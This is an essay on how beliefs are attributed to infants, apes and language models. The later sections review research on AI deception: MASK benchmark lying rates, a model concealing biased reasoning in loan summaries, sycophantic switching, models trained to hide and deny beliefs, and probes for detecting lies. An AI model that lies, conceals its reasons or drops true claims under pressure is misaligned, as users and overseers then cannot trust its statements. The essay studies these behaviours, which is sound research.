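Experiments that measured young children's anticipatory looking have since proved hard to repeat. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds anticipated where someone with a false belief would search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce this with 48 two- to three-year-olds and again with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and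 Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with the original films, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half the toddlers looked towards the place where the actor was about to reach, even when they did not have to consider what she believed, so the method could not test whether they understood false beliefs.

ManyBabies 2, an international consortium, ran the largest study of this kind so far. Its members include researchers who had found the original effects and others who had failed to. The consortium's report, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, covers 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The researchers first tested whether participants distinguish an agent's knowledge from its ignorance, which they expected to be easier than distinguishing true beliefs from false ones.

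All participants watched cartoons of a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse runs into a forked tunnel, comes out of one of its two exits and hides in a box there. In four introductory films, the bear follows and comes out of the same exit. In the test films, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either sees the move or faces away behind a door until it is over. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds while an eye tracker records which exit the viewer looks at.

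When the bear had seen where the mouse went, adults spent about 58% of their looking time on the mouse's exit, counting only time spent looking at one exit or the other. When it hadn't, they spent about 38%. Toddlers showed the opposite of the expected pattern, spending about 56% when the bear knew where the mouse was and about 66% when it didn't.

*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reproduces the consortium's full report, which considers several explanations for where toddlers looked. When the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals, whereas toddlers mostly watched the mouse. Toddlers may have lost track of the bear. A more generous explanation is that they realised the bear was lost and expected the mouse to signal to it so the game could go on. The consortium presents this as speculation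 and proposes testing it with less cooperative characters. Without such a test, it would be too easy to count both the expected result and its opposite as evidence that toddlers understand minds.

The adults looked more at the wrong exit, even though a bear that had seen neither hiding place should have been equally likely to choose either one. They too may have been assuming that anyone who doesn't see will make a mistake.

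*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) draws on a decade of ManyBabies studies. It reports that larger samples have made average effects easier to detect but do not show whether a longer look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference. The failures are a reason to have less confidence in the early positive results, but they do not prove that infants can't attribute beliefs. The ape study used a similar measure with only 41 animals, so its result needs repeating too.

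### A rule for every result

Even a result that repeats reliably may not show that an animal attributes beliefs to others. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking chimpanzee could see all the food, and preferred pieces that its rival had not seen being hidden.

The subordinate chimpanzee might have reasoned that the dominant one was facing away, so it hadn't seen the food and wouldn't go for it. Or it might have relied on a rule that chimpanzees don't go for food if they were facing away when someone hid it, without considering what the dominant one had seen. Both explanations start from the same observable cue and end with the same prediction, so Povinelli and Vonk argued in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) that we explain nothing more by supposing that chimpanzees think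 about mental states. Similarly, infants watching Onishi and Baillargeon's actor might have learned only that people look for things where they last saw them.

Call and Tomasello (2008) replied that although some rule can explain the results of any one experiment, several different kinds of experiment support the same conclusion. They thought the evidence showed that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but at that time they had found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

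Some arithmetic shows why variety matters. Suppose there are five signs that someone has seen a piece of food and six things he may do as a result, such as fetching it or guarding it. An animal that predicts his actions by linking each sign directly to each action needs 5 × 6 = 30 rules. An animal that treats each sign as evidence of a single state, that he has seen the food, and predicts his actions from that state needs only 5 + 6 = 11. If both animals then learn a sixth sign, the second can immediately make all six predictions from it, while the first has to learn each one separately.

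Researchers have looked for this kind of transfer in infants. Perner and Ted Ruffman had argued that a child should show an understanding of false belief in a variety of situations. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) therefore tested 18-month-olds with an actor who was mistaken about which of two toys she was looking at. A rule about where people last saw things does not directly apply to this mistake, but the infants' looking times again fitted the actor's false belief.

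*Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) used a different response: which of two characters toddlers preferred. Each character opened a box for someone who wanted a particular toy. If the characters had not seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the wanted toy used to be. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) also found that apes behaved differently towards people with true and false beliefs when given the chance to help them.

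A single rule about where people search can't easily explain all these results. But some of these measures have problems. McMillan and colleagues report that a study in 37 laboratories failed to confirm that infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones. This makes toddlers' preferences less reliable evidence about beliefs.

### Goggles and barriers

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a more direct test in 1998, which Povinelli and Vonk later refined. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets two people, each wearing one pair, and can beg for food from either. Since it has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, it can't have learned how people in them behave. If it prefers the person who can see, it has presumably used its own experience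 to work out what that person can see.

Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, adapted this idea. Some apes learned from their own experience that a new barrier was opaque, and others learned that it was see-through. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man sees someone hide an object under one of two boxes and then goes behind the barrier. While he is there, someone moves the object and then takes it away. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked to the box where the man would mistakenly search.

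Because both groups saw the same film, nothing visible in it can explain the difference. This is the best evidence here against a rule learned by watching others. But it still depends on anticipatory looking, and a sceptic can propose another rule. An ape might have noticed that it did not react to events on the other side of the opaque barrier when it was behind the barrier itself, and expected the same of the man, without thinking about seeing. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews argues that Povinelli and Vonk's proposed experiment is open to their own objection. She suggests testing whether chimpanzees look for explanations when someone behaves oddly, instead of asking them to predict behaviour.

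Povinelli has since become more pessimistic. Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that the animals' reasoning about what they could perceive would have explained any possible result of one of their own experiments. They think the problem is general, because an animal can make sense of a task only if it resembles something familiar, and the animal can then use that resemblance to solve the task without higher-order reasoning. Povinelli adds that thoughts about mental states depend on perceiving objects and events, and that these perceptions are always enough to explain the results.

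If "rule" can mean any pattern linking what an animal perceives to what it does, no experiment can exclude every rule. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem similarly implies that behaviour alone cannot exclude any goal, since some decision procedure would make the goal fit the behaviour. But an explanation that would have fitted every possible result gets no support from the actual one. Experiments can still refute rules stated in advance, and a sceptic's case weakens each time they have to add a new rule to explain a result.

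### Whether the lower explanation should win

Many researchers would still prefer the rule when the evidence doesn't settle the question, citing the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Morgan's canon, from 1894, holds that we must not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if we can interpret it as the result of a lower one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most people now read this as a principle of simplicity but disagree about what counts as simple. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* argues that this reading misrepresents the canon.

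The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. The animal with 30 rules uses only "lower" processes, but the one with 11 links has less to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of reversed goals also showed that simplicity may not favour any explanation over the others.

Morgan was cautious because evolution could have made animal minds very different from ours. This is a good reason not to assume that a chimpanzee thinks as we do, but it is not evidence that the chimpanzee relies on simple rules. A researcher who always assumes the lower process will less often credit animals with abilities they lack, but will more often miss abilities they have. Dacey (2018), in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, argues that researchers should treat no explanation as the default and should compare them all on the whole of the evidence. According to *Cognitive Simplicity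 as an Idealisation*, simplicity can help researchers think of hypotheses but should not be used to choose between them.

The canon seems best used as a reminder to look for a simple rival explanation and design an experiment that could refute it. Researchers who haven't done the experiment can't use the canon to declare the rival correct.

### Testing the ship's dog

The same approach works for ordinary beliefs about the world. Suppose the ferry has a dog that runs to a locker whenever the steward rattles his keys. It may believe that there are biscuits in the locker, or the sound may trigger a habit. (People ask a similar question about machines that mislead them, which may be deceiving deliberately or repeating what training has rewarded.)

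To tell the explanations apart, the steward first writes down what each one predicts. He then lets the dog watch him carry the biscuits from the locker to a chest on deck on some days, and an empty tin on others, using the same movements. After each move, he rattles his keys as usual.

| Explanation | After he moves the biscuits | After he moves the tin |
|---|---|---|
| The dog believes the biscuits are where it last saw them | Chest | Locker |
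| The sound triggers a run to the locker | Locker | Locker |
| The dog goes wherever he last put something | Chest | Chest |

The sound is the same on both kinds of day, so it can't explain a difference between them. The smell of the biscuits could, so he secretly removes them before each test, as Krupenye and colleagues removed King Kong, and wipes both containers. The dog might also be reading his face, so a colleague who doesn't know what he moved rattles the keys instead.

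If the dog passes, he can test whether its behaviour transfers by blocking its usual route to the chest, or by putting the chest where the dog must push it open rather than scratch at it. A belief about where the biscuits are should guide these new actions too, while a habit of running along one passage should not. A sceptic could still propose that the dog follows a rule of using any available means to reach the place where it last saw biscuits whenever it wants one. But that rule would describe much of what a dispositionalist means by saying that the dog believes the biscuits are there.

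## Judging what language models believe from their outputs

The steward's tests work partly because the dog has never learned how an animal with beliefs is supposed to behave, whereas a language model has learned something similar from its training. Its developers train it to continue text written by people, which is full of opinions, doubts and changes of mind, and then reward it for answers that people like. Suppose the ferry's owner gives a model the inspection records and it writes "I'm fairly confident that the hull is sound". We would expect a sentence like this whether or not the model has anything like a belief about the hull.

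### Why human-like statements prove little

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews raised this difficulty about judging feelings and called it the gaming problem. Human text is full of the behaviour we normally take as a sign of pain or pleasure. A system trained on that text can reproduce this behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the system feels anything.

Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a similar argument about mimicry. A harmless hoverfly has a wasp's stripes because birds treat stripes as a sign of a sting. Once we know why the hoverfly has them, we can't infer from the stripes that it stings. Likewise, if a system writes human-sounding sentences because its makers selected it for sounding human, we can't infer from the sentences alone that it has whatever produces such sentences in people.

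The model's sentence about the hull may be almost as probable without a belief as with one, in which case, by Bayes' rule, it should hardly change our minds about whether the model has the belief. But these arguments were about consciousness, and they are weaker for belief. An interpretationist would count a mimic as a believer if it reproduced the whole pattern of a believer's choices, and not just the believer's phrases.

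We also know little about what language models want. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing any two helps us work out the third. We can't assume a language model's goals as safely as the steward assumed that the dog wanted biscuits, so we often have to infer its beliefs and goals together. In plain conversation, a model also does nothing except produce text. We could compare the engineer's announcement with her refusal to board, but if a model calls the hull sound in one reply and unsound in another, neither reply is obviously better evidence of what it believes.

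Researchers have one advantage over the harbour investigator because they can ask a model a question, then ask it something else in a new conversation that contains no trace of the first. If the investigator offered the engineer a bet, the offer might change her opinion, and he could not go back and question her as she was before it.

### Comparing a stated probability with a decision

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this advantage in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a certain illness and, in a separate conversation, whether they would diagnose the same patient with the illness, rule it out or decline to decide.

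We can test whether a language model's stated probability that a patient is ill is the belief behind its decisions without assuming that the model has any particular goals. If it is, the probability must include everything about the illness that the model uses in deciding. As the probability rises, the model must also shift towards decisions that are better if the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of being ill, diagnoses 100 of them with the illness and clears the rest. If 40 of the diagnosed patients and only 20 of the cleared patients turn out to be ill, the model fails the first requirement, because it used information that the 30% left out.

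Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four medical tasks, and all 16 combinations failed the first requirement. The failures were mostly small for the better models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, compared with 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. In nine combinations, decisions clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and in one they clearly violated this requirement.

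The tests do assume that what the model wants depends only on its decision and on whether the patient is ill. If it could also care about other details of the case for their own sake, any behaviour would be consistent with some set of goals and no beliefs about the illness, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Passing the tests would not prove much either, because a model that chose its probabilities and decisions at random would meet the first requirement, and Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated deceiver could meet both.

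Models are bad at deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that their stated confidence is informative, but that they tend to keep answering even when the instructions heavily penalise mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 10 and declining scores 0. A model that is 80% confident can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points from answering, so it should decline. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence that models state in ordinary question-and-answer tests with their behaviour in interactive tasks, and found that the two do not match.

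The model's choice does not prove that its stated confidence differs from its real credence. Training may have rewarded the model for answering, so that it values an answer more than the instructions specify. If giving any answer is worth an extra 3 points to it, answering at 80% confidence has an expected value of 1.8 points, and its choice is consistent with its stated confidence. The engineer's refusal to board was ambiguous in the same way.

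### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) suppose that a model has a hidden degree of belief about each case, a number *z* between 0 and 1. They also suppose that each of the model's answers reflects *z* imperfectly, so they don't treat any single answer as the belief. If they are right, an observer who works out *z* from some of the answers should be able to predict the others.

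They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether she had chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves among them, it read part of a game and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In scientific forecasting, it read about a social science experiment and judged whether people in one condition would score higher on average than people in the other.

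Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the disease (or its equivalent) was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice among ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 formed four sets, each presenting the same choice in three ways. One set was:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
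- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if she has the disease and loses 1 point if she doesn't.
- Decide whether to screen her, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening someone healthy.

An agent that maximises expected value should say yes to all three if its credence *p* is above 0.2, because 4*p* > 1 − *p* exactly when *p* > 0.2.

For each yes-or-no prompt, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

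log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of *z*), with β greater than 0.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for every patient, so only *z* can explain why a model screens one patient and not another. Because β is positive, a higher *z* makes "yes" more likely. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely when the log-odds of *z* equals −α ÷ β, and Smolin and Wilder take this value of *z* as the model's threshold for acting. To give *z* a scale, they assume that the model's numerical probability equals *z* on average.

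They estimated the formula's constants from some of the cases and made predictions about others. They inferred *z* from a model's three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, and they also predicted the judgements from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. This means that when a model answered the same prompt differently in two cases, the predictions put the cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The concordance was far lower for weak models. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not improve the predictions.

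Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two domains and two ways of presenting the choice, then tested it on the remaining domain and presentation. Its predictions for the strongest models remained accurate. For the best models, the numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. So simply asking such a model how likely something is seems to work well, at least when it has no reason to mislead.

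Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision under a stated threshold. People are also sensitive to how a choice is framed, and reluctance to bet could be risk aversion, so this doesn't show that the models lacked beliefs. Their decisions still varied with *z*, but their thresholds differed from those in the instructions. The strongest models showed hardly any such effect.

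For an interpretationist, these results are good evidence that capable models have degrees of belief about such cases, because attributing a single credence lets an observer predict unseen choices. The results also weaken the mimicry argument. A system could imitate a doctor's phrases without tracking how likely each patient is to be ill, but it could hardly imitate how a consistent doctor's decisions fit together without tracking something like that likelihood.

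A sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A hospital calculator could work out a patient's risk of kidney disease from her profile and compare it with whatever threshold the user types in. It would pass the kidney test almost perfectly. Dennett, who attributed beliefs to a good chess program, might attribute a few to the calculator as well. Someone who finds that absurd could reply that the calculator can't play Werewolf, but would then have to explain why the range of tasks a system can do matters so much. A representationalist would object instead that, because every prompt repeats the patient's whole profile, a model could produce each estimate from scratch without storing anything.

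### Looking for contradictions under pressure

Unlike these experiments, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a reason to hide what they believed. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided that it also answers related questions consistently. Under the paper's definition, a model lies if it then states something contrary to this belief in order to make someone accept the statement as true.

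Each of the researchers' 1,500 examples concerns a fact that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model records which answer each reply gives. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the researchers treat the model as having no belief about the fact. If the neutral answers agree, they count the reply under pressure as a lie if it contradicts those answers, but not if it is evasive.

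By this measure, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in about 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Ren and colleagues' distinction between honesty and accuracy is of more lasting value. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers, but they were not more honest. Checking answers only against the facts would not have revealed this difference.

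A prompt can change what a model takes to be true, so a model might change its mind between two prompts, just as the engineer might have changed hers between March and her announcement. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided prompts that claimed to offer new evidence. They also tried to write scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody, but they did not check separately whether the model intended to mislead anyone.

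### Lying, playing a part or being persuaded

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that a contradiction of this kind is enough to identify deliberate deception. In one MASK scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House after an incident that nobody else knows about. When the president asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the reply also described the agent snapping to attention and locking eyes with the president. Gemini seems to have been writing fiction, in which case it wasn't lying when it made the agent lie.

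Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to receive such prompts in real use. The Gemini models found most of the MASK scenarios much less plausible than prompts taken from real applications. When asked who would be likely to write the MASK scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. This doesn't establish that it regarded the scenario as fictional when answering the president, because the question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

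A model can also give a false answer as a clumsy way of obeying instructions. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to make a biological weapon, and told the model to reply only with a letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would presumably not have explained this, though Gemma may have been trying to do so and been unable to suppress the explanation.

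A model that misleads someone may be following a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. The case is less clear for a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been concealing its reasons to avoid detection, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by telling the model that nobody is checking the summaries, since a habit should persist but concealment might not.

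Smith and colleagues also argue that a prompt can change a model's belief instead of making it lie. In a conversation's opening instructions, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, and kept saying so after they wrote "You can stop roleplaying now". The same sentence almost always made it abandon the characters in the MASK scenarios. It also made Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen when the opening instructions had said "Pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that the plain instruction had changed what Gemini believed it was.

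Contrasting the prompts in this way is sensible, but the result has another possible explanation. Companies often have a model answer customers under their own brand name. Gemini may have treated "You are Qwen" as a lasting instruction about how to present itself, and "Pretend you are Qwen" as role-play that anyone could end. If so, telling it to stop role-playing would work only in the second case, whatever it believed. Gemini did sometimes give up the identity when Smith and colleagues presented convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen. Its belief may have changed, or it may have become less willing to follow the instruction.

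Comparing answers on a single fact can miss deception too. In one MASK scenario, a visitor to a church with rodents asked whether the staff knew of any. The model admitted that they did, but invented the reassuring detail that the rodents kept well away from the sanctuary. MASK scored the reply as honest because the reply was right about the one fact being checked.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A plan to mislead the user in this reasoning is strong evidence of deception. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of honesty, because the written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Agents that operate software can provide better evidence. Suppose a model both answers passengers' questions and runs a ferry's maintenance schedule. If it tells passengers that the hull is sound and then orders emergency plating, the order is strong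 evidence that it did not believe what it told them. Smith and colleagues favour studying such settings, but warn that a model's actions in them have more possible explanations and that it may still treat a realistic setting as a role.

### Whether the beliefs last

Walton's definition makes stability part of belief, so it should be hard to talk a model out of its beliefs. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this with propositions anyone would expect to be secure: the Earth is not flat, 2 + 2 = 4, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They chose most of these because many other beliefs depend on them. Someone who gave up 2 + 2 = 4, for example, would have to rethink counting and measurement.

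They tried to argue models out of these propositions, testing eight available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They appealed to friendship and trust, told the model that it only repeated its training data, exploited its earlier concessions and criticised its way of arguing, but offered no evidence against the propositions. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement.

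Every model gave way to some appeal or argument. The older ones often yielded to appeals to friendship. When asked to trust the user's judgement over its own, GPT-4o said that the Earth was flat and described a world in which ships recede without dipping below the horizon. Some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but not philosophical arguments. They conceded that they could not independently validate their own reasoning, and accepted that they therefore couldn't reject the false claim. Sokol and colleagues think that an agent with a core belief would have kept that belief and admitted that it couldn't answer the argument.

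That is a reasonable expectation, but the experiment doesn't show how fragile the models' commitments are. Each model had five attempts at each proposition, and a single lapse counted against it. The summary of results also combines suspending judgement about 2 + 2 = 4 with saying that the answer is 5, which is a much greater failure. Sokol and colleagues did not have the same conversations with people, or test whether the models gave up less central beliefs more easily.

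It is also unclear whether the models stopped believing the propositions they denied. In some messages, the user demanded that the model say outright, without caveats, that the proposition was false, so the model might have said so just to comply. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to merely play along and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they accept that a model may have been accommodating the user without saying so. It would be useful next to give the model a practical task in the same conversation, such as planning a flight from Chile to Australia. If it still chose a route that makes sense only on a globe, it would have committed itself to the claim that the Earth is flat without believing it.

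### Whose belief it is

Suppose the ferry's owner and the harbour authority question the same language model on the same morning, and it tells the owner that the hull is sound but tells the authority that the hull is not. Whether it has contradicted itself depends on what "it" refers to. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates.

One candidate for what holds the beliefs is the model, the fixed set of numbers that training produced. Its behaviour varies so much between conversations that David Chalmers and other philosophers doubt that any one set of beliefs and desires could describe it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because successive replies in a conversation may come from computers in different cities, each handling many other conversations.

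A more promising candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward internal results from earlier words. For example, researchers found that Claude had chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme to end a line before it began writing the line. If another model took over halfway through, it would have the words so far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a conversation that switches models probably involves two minds in succession. Chalmers prefers to say that one mind continues throughout.

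They add two candidates based on personas, which are stable characters with fairly coherent beliefs and values. Developers train a model to act as a helpful assistant, but a long conversation about its own experience can gradually lead it to speak as a conscious being that wants autonomy. On one view, a new mind has replaced the assistant within that conversation. On the other, each persona is a single mind present in every conversation where the model adopts it.

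One mind could last through a change of persona, just as most people would say that the railway worker Phineas Gage was still Gage after an iron rod passed through his head and radically changed his personality. The new persona also has access to everything the old one wrote and worked out, which would be strange if they were separate minds. But a persona's beliefs and values are more consistent than those of a conversation that switches between personas, so an observer can predict the persona better. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the single conversation and both kinds of persona remain serious candidates.

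Smolin and Wilder measured how far beliefs differ between runs of one model. For 30 cases in each domain, they had a model reason about the case five separate times and asked it for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in its answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning did. So runs of a model seem to share much of what they believe, and to diverge as they think.

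If beliefs belong to single conversations, the owner and the authority may have consulted two believers who disagree. The same objection applies to MASK, because it compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally in a separate conversation. The comparison reveals a lie only if the belief is present in both conversations. That is a fair assumption for a fact the model learned in training, such as the capital of Spain, but a much less safe one for a conclusion about a particular hull, which the model may have reached by different reasoning each time.

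## Looking inside a language model for its beliefs

Researchers who doubt a language model's answer about the hull can examine the calculation that produced it. They can record every number the model computed while processing the inspection records, change some of them and run the calculation again. The investigator can't do anything like this to the engineer. But the researchers still have to infer the model's beliefs from indirect evidence. Reading Alice's poker program would reveal her goal only to someone who knew what its variables stood for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a language model.

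### Activations and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which updates them using the lists for earlier tokens. We call the numbers at a given layer the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. In "The city of Paris is in France", the activations for the last token can carry information about the whole sentence.

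A probe is a simple classifier that tries to recover a property of the sentence from these numbers. To train one, researchers run many true and false sentences through the model and record the activations at the last token of each. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a linear probe. They subtract the average activations from each recording, which leaves the numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and calculate

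*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*x*₄₀₉₆.

Training adjusts the probe's weights *w* until *p* is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. If there were only two activations, with weights of 1 and 0.5, a sentence with values of 2 and −1 would have *z* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe gives that the sentence is true.

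The training labels record whether each sentence is true, not whether the model believes it. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about which sentences are true. This is not enough to show that the model believes them, since an atlas also contains information about which country Paris is in but has no beliefs.

### Finding truth without labels

Labels also restrict training to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided them by relying on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They gave a model each question with both answers, and searched for a direction that would assign the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with the smallest possible value of

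[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)².

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second is large when neither probability is close to 0. The two terms add up to 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, to 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and to 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by first showing them other questions with wrong answers. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model apparently contained better answers than it gave. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the formula can't determine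 which end of the direction is "true", and Burns and colleagues used whichever choice made the probe more accurate.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that neither this method nor training with labels generalised well. They rebuilt an earlier team's probes, which were trained on labelled statements. At the model's last layer, the probes classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts correctly. When the statements were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer. The probes had evidently picked up some feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences but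 not elsewhere.

### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Later work has explained some of these failures. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple sentences about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. But between the fourth and tenth layers they misclassified almost all negated sentences, labelling "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, for example. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, perhaps because those layers represent the meaning of the whole sentence. Probing too early a layer can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier result, since they used late layers, though of a different model.

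The same probes did badly when the model had to work something out in several steps, such as whether exactly two cities on a list of five are in Germany. They were reliable mainly for facts that a model can recall, whereas a model has to combine dozens of inspection records to reach a verdict on a hull.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But none worked well on what the researchers call sycophantic lying, where a model answers a science question, a user with a relevant degree prefers another answer, and the model switches to it. The probes ranked an honest answer above a dishonest one only about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. However, some of these answers may not have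 been lies. A model might change its mind because the user has a doctorate in mathematics, and a probe that classed its new answer as true would then be right.

A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on every one, so a shared direction exists, even though training on a single kind doesn't find it. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers are still debating whether models encode truth along one direction or in a more complicated way. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions, and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two categories. An ordinary probe has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, even if the model has no belief about it.

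More training data won't help if all of it has the same gap. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes trained only on situations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer is always the expected answer in these situations, so a probe may have learned to detect either. In a yes-or-no task where the model is supposed to deceive, the two answers are opposites. A probe that learned to detect the expected answer will get every question backwards, although the model may still contain information about the truth.

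To test whether probes detect lies, researchers need models that are definitely lying. This raises the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues described, because a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something and checked that the hidden belief affected other tasks. One model had learned to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's sex. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form and explained why in its written reasoning.

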